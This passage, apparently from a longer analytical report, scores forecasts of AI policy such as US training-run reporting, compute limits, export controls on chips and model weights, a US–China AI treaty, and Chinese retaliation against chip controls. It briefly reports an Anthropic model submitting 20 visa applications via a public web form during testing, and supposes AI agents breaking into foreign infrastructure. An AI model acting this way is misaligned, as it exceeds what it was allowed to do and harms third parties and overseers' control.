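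Commerce met the deadline or came very close. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order*, published on 29 January 2024, the government had used the Defense Production Act, which gives it powers over industry, to compel developers to report. The department sent mandatory surveys to selected companies that month and collected their first responses, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*.

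No permanent rule followed. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) calls the January exercise a "pilot survey". AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed the proposal as unfinished that November. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. This was just under a year after the White House announced that developers had to report.

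The government required reports before 2026, so the forecast came true on a lenient reading, but it failed on a strict one because no requirement was in force when 2026 began. A strict judge could also object that a pilot survey of selected companies isn't a general requirement. The survey may not have covered many training runs, since Commerce estimated in September 2024 that zero to 15 companies had models or computing clusters large enough to qualify.

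The 15% forecast has a Brier score (its squared error) of 0.0225 if the answer is no and 0.7225 if it is yes, which is 32 times as large. The lenient reading is closer to ordinary usage. If someone asks whether a couple will marry by 2026, a wedding in 2024 counts even if they divorce a year later. But the participants were looking for policies that would reduce the risk of human extinction, and whether a requirement lasts matters a great deal for that purpose.

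A later Metaculus question avoided the problem by adding a few words that would have settled the workshop's question too. Under its criteria, copied in *Trump elected president -> AI model reporting requirements in place*, a regulation must be in place on 31 December 2025 and must require companies to provide three listed kinds of information.

If "by 2026" means the end of 2026, a new requirement could still arrive in the last weeks of the year. Nothing since January 2025 has clearly restored the old requirement. Trump's executive order of June 2026 invited developers to show the government new models before release, but under its text in the Federal Register, it cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or advance approval. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and New York will require much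 the same from 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Neither state's law requires developers to tell the federal government about each large training run.

### The two presidents

The forecasts about presidents are hard to settle because Aldred doesn't explain what would count as a stance against "AI racing". Biden's White House said his executive order would ensure that "America leads the way" in AI, which sounds more like joining a race than opposing one. Trump, who was president for most of 2025, revoked the order on his first day. By autumn 2026 he was calling demands for AI regulation a "hoax", according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. That was after the deadline, but it makes it seem unlikely that he made a statement against racing in 2025 that has been overlooked.

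The answer for China's president, Xi Jinping, is less certain than the one for the American president. A lenient judge might accept any speech calling for countries to cooperate on AI, while a strict one would require him to say that countries or companies should stop racing. The scores below use "no" for both presidents.

### Compute limits after a catastrophe

Participants also put the chance that the US government would impose compute limits by 2025 at 30% if a "moderate AI catastrophe" happened first, and 10% if it didn't. They repeatedly argued that such a catastrophe would act as a warning and win support for policies that had been politically impossible. The compute forecast is the closest to a response forecast among the workshop's published forecasts whose deadlines have passed, but it isn't quite one, because the government would be reacting to an event and not to another party's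 rule.

The workshop defined a "moderate catastrophe" very loosely, as any disaster, or series of disasters within 30 days, that led a senior official of a permanent member of the UN Security Council to make a public statement of concern. A cabinet member's statement was enough, and the definition set no minimum for deaths or damage. Participants gave such an event an 80% chance by 2030, compared with 2% for an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population.

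Events in October 2026 show how little it might take to meet this definition. Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form during testing. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that none were processed and no agency systems were compromised. The White House's Super Intelligence Force then told AI companies they had to report and fix such incidents (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). A week later it warned them that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

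If a cabinet member had expressed concern in similar words, a lenient judge could have ruled that 20 unprocessed visa applications were a moderate catastrophe, while a strict judge would first have looked for evidence of a disaster. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that, as of November 2026, incidents disclosed by leading developers had caused no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion.

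These incidents came after the 2025 deadline. But the five governments have dozens of ministers, and on a lenient reading, one minister's alarm about a fake video could be enough to meet the condition. It was therefore probably met on that reading, but probably not on a strict one.

The outcome is easier to judge than the condition. Aldred describes compute restrictions as limits on how much computing power developers may use in training runs, and the US government set no such limits by 2025. Biden's order required reports above a threshold but didn't forbid crossing it. Forecasters answering Metaculus' *Will the US or California require licenses to train large AI models* (2023) eventually put the chance of even a licensing requirement before 2026 at 0.1%.

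The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closest to a limit. It expanded licence requirements for advanced chips and added controls on the export of trained models, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, but the Commerce Department withdrew it before companies had to comply. Counting export rules as limits would also make the question pointless, because the United States already restricted chip exports to China when the participants answered it.

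We can therefore score one of the two conditional forecasts. The squared error is 0.09 if a moderate catastrophe occurred, since the forecast for that case was 30%, and 0.01 if none occurred, since the forecast was then 10%.

Neither score tests the participants' main claim, which was that a catastrophe would triple the chance of compute limits, from 10% to 30%. Suppose a catastrophe did occur. A sceptic who put the chance of limits at 10% with or without a catastrophe gave a 90% chance to the actual outcome, no limits, while the participants gave it 70%. The evidence favours the sceptic by only 9 to 7. The sample-size formula used earlier for Green and Armstrong's experts implies that distinguishing a response rate of 30% from one of 10% would take about 20 independent catastrophes.

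The October 2026 mandate fits the participants' reasoning, because the Trump administration had preferred voluntary measures until the incidents came to light. But the mandate required incident reports, not compute limits, and Aydogan notes that the announcement specified no penalties. The Biden administration, by contrast, had required reports on training without a disaster prompting it.

The workshop's forecasts also fit together badly. Any compute limits adopted by 2025 would normally count towards the forecast for 2027, so their overall chance by 2025 should not exceed the 15% given for 2027. The forecasts for 2025 were 10% without a moderate catastrophe and 30% with one, so the chance of such a catastrophe by then could be no more than 25%. But a steady risk that reached 80% by the start of 2030 would have reached about a third by the start of 2025, which implies a chance of nearly 17%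 for compute limits. The gap is small, and it may have arisen because different people answered the two questions or because participants expected most of the danger to come later in the decade.

One forecast did concern how AI developers would respond to a rule. Participants gave a 51% chance that more than ten developers would be at the forefront of AI in 2030 without compute limits, and a 68% chance with them, reasoning that limits would stop the leaders from pulling away. The forecast can't be scored before 2030, and if governments never adopt limits, only the 51% estimate can be scored. Participants also estimated how many developers would be at the forefront when transformative AI arrives (AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did). The median estimate was four, and the upper quartile was seven. These estimates are hard to reconcile with an even chance of more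 than ten in 2030, unless participants expected transformative AI to arrive at a very different time.

### The scores

The strict reading below counts the reporting requirement as a failure because it didn't last, and assumes that no moderate catastrophe occurred by 2025. The lenient reading counts the requirement as a success and assumes that a moderate catastrophe did occur by then. The figures are squared errors on a scale from 0 to 1.

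| Forecast | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting of training runs (15%) | 0.0225 | 0.7225 |
| US president (8.5%) | 0.0072 | 0.0072 |
| Chinese president (5%) | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Compute limits by 2025 (10% strict, 30% lenient) | 0.0100 | 0.0900 |
| **Workshop's Brier score** | **0.011** | **0.206** |
| 50% for every question | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| No-change forecast | 0 | 0.250 |

Measured against a forecast of 50% on every question, the workshop's skill score is 96% on the strict reading and 18% on the lenient one. The no-change forecast, which gives every new policy a probability of zero, is perfect on the strict reading but wrong about reporting on the lenient one. The workshop participants were also wrong about reporting, and they beat the no-change forecast on the lenient reading only because they had allowed a 15% chance of being wrong.

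The ruling on reporting accounts for about 90% of the difference between the two readings. If a speech by Xi about cooperation also counted as opposing an AI race, the workshop's score on the lenient reading would rise to 0.431, far worse than the score for forecasting 50% on every question. A scorer could therefore make the participants look accurate or inaccurate by choosing how to read two sentences.

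Four questions are too few to show much about the participants' accuracy, even if everyone agreed on the outcomes. If the workshop's probabilities were exactly right and the questions were independent, there would have been a 48% chance of at least one of the four events happening on the lenient reading, and a 66% chance of none happening on the strict reading. Neither result should much change how far a reader trusts the participants' forecasts.

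The questions aren't independent either. An administration that opposed an AI race would also be more likely to limit compute and require reports, and the November 2024 election changed the likely answers to all the American questions at once. A forecaster who correctly expected American politics to turn against AI regulation would have looked skilled on several questions because of one good guess.

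Still, the reporting forecast is some reason to be cautious about experts' pessimism. The participants concluded that meaningful American action on AI before 2027 was unlikely, but within six months the president ordered one of the measures they had considered. An AI company that took the 15% forecast as a reason not to prepare would have had little time to comply. Anyone who expected the requirement to last would also have been wrong, and the workshop published no separate forecast of how long a policy would survive.

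### Questions still open

Three of the forecasts in the first table were still open in early December 2026. If "by 2027" means before the start of 2027, the two with that deadline had only a few weeks left.

Compute limits look unlikely to arrive in time. Several bills in Congress would impose mandatory federal rules on AI developers, but none had become law by late November, according to Tam's *United States*. The Commerce Department drafted an export rule that tied licence requirements to how much computing capacity a buyer planned, but withdrew it in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. Even if Commerce had adopted the rule, judges would have had to decide whether a limit on foreign buyers was the kind of restriction the participants meant.

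Judges could also disagree about the question on programmatic access. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. An order about one company's model is very different from the policy the participants were forecasting, which was meant to stop models from improving themselves, but a lenient judge might still count the order as a limit on access.

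Of the open questions, the one on chip firmware is the most likely to resolve yes. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track where advanced AI chips are and tell the government if they suspect that prohibited users have obtained them, according to Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen (2026), in *UPDATE 6-US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*. In early December, the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress has passed that package every year for half a century.

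Even then, the law might not match the forecast. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. That version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips, so a law passed in December 2026 could take effect before 2028. But the participants forecast firmware that tracks what chips are used for. The bill's mechanism would be meant to detect chips in forbidden places, and it could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits.

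If all three open questions end in no, the workshop's lenient score over seven forecasts will improve to 0.122, compared with 0.143 for the no-change forecast. If the chip law counts as a yes and the other two end in no, the score will be 0.245, barely better than forecasting 50% every time. Researchers should wait for all the deadlines to pass before updating the record. A question can resolve yes as soon as a law passes, but it can resolve no only at its deadline, so adding results as they arrive would make the participants look less accurate than they were.

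## Forecasts of government action on AI models and of a US–China treaty

Since the 2023 workshop, larger or more regular groups have forecast similar government actions. They include the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts and superforecasters, users of the Metaculus platform, and forecasters on a platform run by the American research organisation RAND. The table abbreviates their questions.

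| Forecast | When made | Probability | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, UK or EU restricts an AI system's initial public release by 2030 | May–June 2026 | 50% | A US order of June 2026 did not count |
| US export controls on some generative AI software before 2026 | About January 2025 | 75% | Depends on whether a withdrawn rule counts |
| New US controls on AI chips, cloud access or model weights in 2025 | July 2025 | 56% | Depends on whether a suspended rule counts |
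| The same | December 2025 | 10% | The same |
| US and China sign an AI treaty before 2030 | 2025 | 26% | Open |
| US and China are party to an AI treaty by 2030 | 2025 | 16% | Open |

These forecasts all concern adoption. In a 2026 survey, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy think tank, asked what effects a binding treaty would have.

### Restricting a model before its release

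Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the expert panel forecast when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 25% chance of this by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave a 50% chance by 2030. If each date means the start of the year, the experts' three figures almost exactly match a constant 17% chance per year.

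In April, Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos Preview model to the public. The law firm Paul, Weiss calls this a first, and a wake-up call for many in government. Panelists who expected an early restriction took the decision as a sign that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to act. They thought the first restriction might come under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, which takes effect in August 2026 and lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Panelists who expected a later date argued that governments needn't step in if companies hold back dangerous models themselves. They also argued that governments usually regulate how people use a technology, and seldom stop a developer from publishing it.

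On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government issued an export-control directive suspending all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute ruled that the directive didn't count, because Anthropic had already released both models.

On the question as written, the directive slightly supports the panelists who gave later dates. It limited who could use models that were already available, which is the kind of action those panelists had said governments prefer. The panelists who expected early action were right that a government would soon intervene against particular models. Their forecast is also more useful to an AI company planning its sales, because the company loses its foreign customers whether the order comes before or after a release.

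If the directive had come before the release, it would have been a good, though not conclusive, reason to shift forecasts towards earlier dates. A forecaster who saw a 50% chance of a restriction within a year would have given an order on that particular day about 3.7 times the probability implied by the panel's steady 17%. The directive did not meet the criteria, so it is weaker evidence, and nobody has a record of how often such orders are followed by restrictions on release.

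Scorers should not give partial credit for near misses. If they credited forecasters for an order that nearly qualified, they would also have to deduct credit when an action barely qualified, such as a European regulator delaying a minor chatbot by a week. It would be better to also ask forecasters at the outset whether a government will restrict access to any AI model on safety grounds, before or after release. The directive would probably have settled this second question, although someone would have had to decide whether export-control grounds counted as safety grounds.

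The Forecasting Research Institute said it would watch for government action on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and related models. Trump's June order, which invited developers to show the government new models, clearly does not meet the criteria, and neither does the October mandate on incident reports.

A restriction before release may also be hard to defend in an American court. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) classify limits on openly releasing a model, or on letting outside software connect to it, as prior restraints, which are government orders that stop speech before publication. American courts seldom uphold them. If a court blocked such an order within days, the people scoring forecasts would have to decide whether the government had restricted the release.

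Another answer from the same survey suggests that the panel expected governments to act without waiting for a disaster. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event before the end of 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031. This is approximate, because the two median answers may come from different people. But even if every such event led to a restriction, it would account for less than a third of the 50% chance of a restriction by 2030.

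No disaster on that scale preceded the June directive or Biden's reporting requirement, which fits the panel's view better than the workshop's emphasis on catastrophe. But neither measure limited computing power, so the workshop participants could still be right about the policy they had in mind.

### Export controls on software and model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. If a government controls only chips, a rival can therefore still obtain the finished model instead of training its own.

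In about January 2025, 74 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Will the US enact export controls for some generative AI software* gave a combined probability of 75%, with a range of 50% to 80%, that this would happen by the start of 2026. The Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which controlled exports of some trained models, that same month and withdrew it in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

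Whether the forecast was right depends mainly on what "enact" means. If publishing a legally valid rule is enough, the answer is yes and the squared error is 0.0625. If the controls had to bind someone, the answer is no and the squared error is 0.5625, nine times as large. A judge could also object that weights are data, not software. The first reading seems closer to the normal meaning of "enact", but the second would have been more useful to a company that had spent the spring preparing to comply.

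Forecasters could deal with this problem, which also affected the workshop's question on reporting, by giving a separate probability that a measure will survive once adopted. If they gave a 75% chance of adoption and a 30% chance that the measure, if adopted, would survive to the end of the year, the chance of it being in force at the deadline would be about 23%. A company could have used both forecasts to decide how much to spend on preparing.

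We also need to know whether the forecasters said 75% before or after the rule came out in mid-January. An earlier forecast would have been a prediction about the Commerce Department, while a later one would mostly have been a guess about how Metaculus would judge a published rule. If we can't tell which it was, the forecast is little evidence of skill, whatever its score.

The June 2026 directive came less than six months after the Metaculus deadline. It was an export control on access to two generative AI models, so it would have been a strong candidate for "yes" if the question had run for another year. Forecasters may have been roughly right about the direction of American policy but wrong about the date, though their scores depend only on whether the event happened by the deadline.

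Controls on weights may be easier to defend legally than limits on release. Mark and Scher think the constitutional protection of free speech probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked more broadly whether the United States would "implement new or expanded export controls" in 2025. Controls on advanced chips, cloud access to AI computing or model weights would count. The consensus forecast was 56% on 31 July, 40% on 26 August and 10% in early December, with 26 days left.

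That looks like a large change of mind, but most of it could simply reflect the shrinking time available. If an event has probability P over D days and the risk is steady, its probability over the last d days is

1 − (1 − P)^(d/D)

A forecaster who started at 56% with 154 days left, and learned only that no new control had been introduced, would have given 49% in late August and 13% in early December. The actual consensus was somewhat lower both times. The December gap was three points, which is small enough to need little explanation, though news that Washington and Beijing had suspended their measures in the autumn may account for part of it.

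Forecasters apparently gave little weight to the short-lived Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which extended existing export restrictions, including those on chips, to subsidiaries of listed companies. If the rule counts as an expansion of chip controls, the July forecast has an error of 0.19 and the December forecast 0.81. If it doesn't count, and nothing else qualified, the errors are 0.31 for July and 0.01 for December.

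The forecasters presumably took "in 2025" to cover only measures taken after the question opened. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) lists a ban on exporting Nvidia's H20 chip to China among the measures taken at the start of Trump's second term, which began in January 2025. If that ban had counted, the answer would already have been yes in July, and nobody should have put the probability at 56%.

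Some policy questions are much easier to forecast than others. In December 2025, forecasters on the same platform, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, were still debating export controls, but they put the chance of substantive federal AI legislation before 2026 at 1%, the same as in June. Congress passed no such law, so the forecast was very accurate, though anyone who predicted no change would have done just as well. The forecasters had much more reason to be uncertain about an export rule, because an agency can issue one on its own authority.

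### A treaty between the United States and China

Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, a collection of questions, includes two about a treaty. One is whether the United States and China will be "party to any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development". In a copy from 2025, Metaculus had already resolved the question as no for 2025, and the forecasts were 16% for 2030 and 25% for 2035. Each date probably refers to the start of the year, since Metaculus resolved the question for 2025 before the year was over.

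The other question is whether the two countries will sign such a treaty. The forecasts were 26% before 2030, 40% before 2035 and 50% before 2040. A country that signs a treaty usually has to ratify it to become a party, and ratification in the United States requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol, for example, but never ratified it.

The two sets of forecasts imply that if the countries sign a treaty, there is roughly a 60% chance that both will also be parties to it by the same date (16 ÷ 26 for 2030 and 25 ÷ 40 for 2035). This may be too high for a treaty that needs 67 votes in the US Senate. The ratio is similar for both dates, which is some evidence that people thought about ratification, but only about 22 people answered the first question and 26 the second, and they weren't necessarily the same people.

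The 2023 workshop's forecast for a treaty on AI transparency was also 16%, but this doesn't mean that the two groups agreed. Governments could promise to share information about AI without letting anyone control or monitor its development, so someone who gave the stricter treaty a 16% chance should normally give a transparency treaty with the same deadline a higher one. Both groups were also small enough for a few people to change the result.

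Since then the two governments have started talks on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng held the first dialogue in New York in September 2026, which Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) describes as part of their regular trade consultations. The dialogue led to an agreement to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced the channel and a further round in November, after Xi's visit to Washington. The governments later scheduled that round for 27 November, according to a Taiwanese news report, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

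The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for instance if an American company's AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure and Beijing took it for a deliberate attack. The investor Stephen Wu points out in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that its value depends on details such as what counts as an incident and who answers at each end. Bessent hoped to use the November talks to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Even a successful exchange would not amount to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development.

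Trump and Xi also discussed military AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, but in the same sentence he referred to "major military actions", which is a narrower promise (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI" is the Trump administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence"). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that China's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems. It also reports that Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 to leave decisions on nuclear weapons to humans.

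With no treaty by early December 2026, a 16% forecast made in 2025 falls to about 12%, assuming the chance of signing one stays steady over time. How much the dialogue raises this depends on how often such talks happen without leading to a treaty. Suppose the countries would almost certainly talk before signing one (95%), and had a 50% chance of talking even if no treaty was coming. The 12% then rises to about 21%. With an 80% chance of talking anyway, it rises only to about 14%.

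The smaller increase seems more reasonable. American and Chinese officials had already held AI safety talks in Geneva in May 2024, and no treaty followed. The leaders' understandings of 2024 and 2026 suggest that the two governments can agree on a general principle about military AI fairly easily, but they are weak evidence of whether either government would accept inspectors or limits on training.

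Trump's position is another reason for doubt. He has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and he will be president for about two of the three years left before 2030. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Kyle Chan, a specialist on Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". His words could mean 16% or 1%, so nobody will be able to compare their accuracy with that of the Metaculus forecast.

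In Geneva, Chinese officials tied progress on AI safety to the removal of American chip controls, according to former Biden officials. In New York they didn't raise the controls at all, The Korea Times reports. Chan thinks China has become more confident of making its own chips. The countries, the subject and most of the controls were the same in both talks, so an expert who used Geneva as the closest analogy would have wrongly expected the same demand. The leaders met in Shenzhen three days after Washington's new chip rule, so the dialogue has survived at least one new dispute.

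### What a binding treaty would do

The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed foreign policy experts from 30 April to 16 June 2026. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses, 237 of which covered every section. Respondents estimated how concentrated the ability to build the most advanced AI would be in 2035, using a slider that ran from two or three capable actors to dozens. They then judged how various events would change that estimate, and 43% said that a binding international treaty would lead to more concentration.

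This is a response forecast, because it predicts how many governments and companies will keep building the most advanced systems after states adopt a treaty. Some developers might close or sell their projects, and countries outside the treaty might start new ones.

Brandt and Segal found the result surprising and suggest that respondents were thinking of Cold War arms control, which tried to limit the number of nuclear powers. Participants in the 2023 workshop made nearly the opposite prediction, that compute limits would leave more developers at the frontier. Both predictions could be correct, because a treaty that licenses three laboratories and closes the rest would concentrate AI development, while one that caps the size of training runs might let slower developers catch up. The survey asked only about "a binding international treaty", so respondents who disagreed may have imagined different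 treaties.

The 43% is also a share of respondents, not a probability, like the 23% that caused the dispute over the expert panel's 2025 survey. The survey results don't show what probability respondents gave to concentration on average. The average would be 32% if the people who chose concentration were 60% sure of it and everyone else gave it a 10% chance, but 64% if those figures were 95% and 40%.

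Nobody can score the forecast yet because no binding treaty exists and the target year is 2035. The respondents didn't seem to expect a treaty soon. More than 80% thought AI governance would be closer to fragmented than coherent in 2035. A plurality saw a deal between the United States and China as the most likely route to a wider binding agreement, which Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, call "a dim prospect".

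Even if states adopted a treaty in 2030 and three developers remained at the frontier in 2035, it would be unclear whether the treaty had reduced the number or rising costs had driven the others out. Before considering any treaty, 46% of respondents already expected the technology to stay in a few hands.

More than 70% of respondents also said that a binding treaty would make AI governance more coherent. Much of this is true by definition, because the survey described full coherence as all major countries following common, enforced rules. Respondents weren't asked separately whether countries would obey the treaty, which is the uncertain part.

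The respondents' backgrounds limit how much weight their view of a treaty deserves. The Council recruited them from its own members and a network of foreign policy institutes. Of those who gave their location, 84% were in North America and 3% in East Asia and the Pacific, although the effect of a treaty would depend heavily on China. Most (73%) rated themselves familiar or deeply familiar with international relations, but only 39% said the same of AI. Answers also varied by age, with 61% of respondents aged 35 to 49 expecting concentration, compared with 32% of those aged 65 or over, the largest group.

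The Council could make the question scorable by asking how many organisations will have a model within a stated distance of the best one at the end of 2033, both if the United States and China ratify a treaty by 2030 that caps training runs and if they don't. Each respondent would give a median and a range for both cases. Scorers could check the forecast for the case that occurred against a published count, but they would still have to use judgment to assess the predicted difference between the two cases.

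## China's responses to American chip controls, 2022–2026

The United States has tightened its chip controls repeatedly since 2022, and each time China has had to decide whether to retaliate. Analysts predicted some of those decisions in print. We can compare their predictions with what China did, which we can't yet do for forecasts of how states would respond to an AI treaty.

### Which predictions to count

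People who look back for predictions tend to remember the accurate ones, so a fair record needs a rule chosen in advance. It should count only predictions published before China responded, include any probabilities the forecasters gave, and keep the failures along with the successes.

In a forecast published on 17 November, Brian Wong expected China to respond to the November 2026 chip rule with targeted measures within the truce. A week later, after China's Commerce Ministry had extended the suspension of its minerals ban, he said Beijing was opting for "calibrated patience over immediate confrontation", according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. The later remark described a decision the ministry had already announced, so it should not count as a second successful forecast.

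Advice doesn't count as a forecast either. Alicia Garcia Herrero said that Chinese officials needed to hold off on rare-earth controls, and they did, but people often give good advice to governments they expect to ignore it.

Statements about what "could" happen are no more useful, because they are correct whatever happens. Michael Deng of Bloomberg Economics, for example, wrote on 17 November that Washington was presenting the rule as closing loopholes, but that it "could" reopen the technology fight if Beijing treated it as a new restriction, The Business Times reported. The Commerce Ministry did call the rule a breach of the leaders' understandings, but the summit that week was still friendly.

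The remaining predictions come from press commentary rather than a forecasting tournament. Journalists chose which analysts to quote, and the analysts chose what to predict. None of the analysts discussed below gave a numerical probability. The sample is also less varied than it looks, because The Business Times, The Straits Times and Hindustan Times all printed reports from one news agency, Bloomberg.

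### How often Beijing retaliated

To judge the analysts, we need to know how often China retaliated in the past. The table lists China's first named countermeasure after each of six American measures. A named countermeasure is a specific legal act, such as an export ban or a complaint to the World Trade Organization, so we exclude protests and unspecified threats.

| American measure | Announced | First named countermeasure | Delay |
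|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools | 7 October 2022 | Complaint to the World Trade Organization, 12 December 2022 | 66 days |
| Wider chip controls | 17 October 2023 | Licences for graphite exports, 20 October 2023 | 3 days |
| Further controls on chips and chipmaking tools | 2 December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US, 3 December 2024 | 1 day |
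| Restriction on Nvidia's H20 chip | 15 April 2025 | None aimed at the restriction | – |
| Affiliates Rule | 29 September 2025 | Wider rare-earth controls, 9 October 2025 | 10 days |
| Limits on renting chips abroad | 16 November 2026 | None by early December, unless the robot controls of 30 November count | 14 days if they count |

China responded with a countermeasure within 30 days in three of the first five cases (60%). The 30-day window for the November 2026 rule ends on 16 December, so that case can't be counted yet. Counting it early because of the robot controls would bias the rate. Counting the 2023 workshop's open questions early would cause the same problem.

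The rate depends heavily on what we count.

| Way of counting | Cases with a countermeasure |
|---|---|
| Within 7 days | 2 of 5 |
| Within 30 days | 3 of 5 |
| Within 90 days | 4 of 5 |
| Within a year | 5 of 5 |
| Within 30 days, restricting exports to the United States alone | 1 of 5 |

The 100% figure for a full year is misleading because it counts the rare-earth controls of October 2025 as a reply to both the Affiliates Rule and the H20 restriction, even though Washington had agreed in July to let Nvidia sell the H20 again. At the other extreme, the 20% figure leaves out the graphite and rare-earth controls because they also applied to exports to other countries, although they still affected American buyers.

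Exact dates also matter. China imposed controls on seven rare earths in April 2025, 11 days before Nvidia disclosed the H20 restriction, and VOA links the controls to Trump's tariffs. A data collector who recorded only the month could easily have counted them as retaliation for the H20 restriction.

The official publication date of the American rules would be a poor starting point for timing China's responses, because both Chinese measures came before publication of the rules they seem to answer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) appeared in the Federal Register on 25 October, five days after China's graphite announcement. The bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) appeared two days after China's minerals ban.

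Some of the matches could also be coincidences, because China restricts exports for other reasons. Suppose it announced a new export restriction once every three months on average, regardless of what Washington did. About 28% of 30-day periods would then contain one, and at least three of five such periods would contain one about 14% of the time. The short delays make coincidence less plausible. Under the same assumption, at least three of five measures would be followed by a Chinese restriction within ten days only about 1% of the time. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests, because I chose ten days after seeing the delays.

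With five cases, the standard 95% confidence interval around the 60% runs from about 15% to 95%. The true figure may well be lower than 60%, because the five cases are all well-known measures, and measures that lead to disputes are more likely to become well known. The list of cases leaves out the AI Diffusion Rule and many additions to the list of restricted Chinese companies.

Even so, the record would have given an analyst a reasonable starting point in November 2026. She might have estimated a 60% chance of some countermeasure within 30 days and a 20% chance of one directed only at the United States. After two weeks without a reply, she should have lowered both estimates, because in three of the earlier cases Beijing had replied within ten days, and in the other two it had not replied within 30.

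### The H200: permission to buy, and a refusal

Governments also have to predict what will happen when they loosen a control. Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in late 2025, and the Commerce Department eased its licensing policy in January 2026. American officials then had to wait for the Chinese government to decide whether Chinese companies could buy the chip.

Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long argued that selling chips to China would make the country dependent on the United States. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* replies that China already depends on American chips, as the smuggling shows, and is still spending heavily on its own chip industry. Nvidia's argument contains two forecasts, that China would buy the chips and that buying them would make it dependent, but the company gave no probability or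 deadline for either.

In April 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a Senate hearing that no Chinese company had bought an H200. He said the Chinese government was trying to keep companies' investment focused on domestic industry, according to The Straits Times' *US-China rivalry over AI and chips intensifies ahead of Trump-Xi summit*. Forecasts that China would refuse the chips looked right at that point.

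By September, Beijing had partly relented and let a small number of technology companies buy limited quantities of the chips, The Korea Times reports. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had since stopped shipping the Hopper chips it was licensed to sell to China, a range that includes the H200, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*.

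A forecaster's score therefore depends on the deadline. Suppose someone in December 2025 gave an 80% chance that a Chinese company would buy an H200. Her squared error would be 0.64 if the deadline were the end of April 2026 and 0.04 if it were the end of September. For a sceptic who said 20%, the two scores would be reversed. Neither would have predicted the several months of refusal followed by purchases under a cap.

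Amanda Hsiao of the consultancy Eurasia Group came closer in May 2026. In the National Committee on American Foreign Policy's *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026), she described Beijing as ambivalent about the H200, partly because it feared that relying on the chip would create new security vulnerabilities. Lutnick had already reported the refusal, so her description doesn't count as a forecast of it. But ambivalence fits the limited purchases that followed better than eager buying or complete refusal does.

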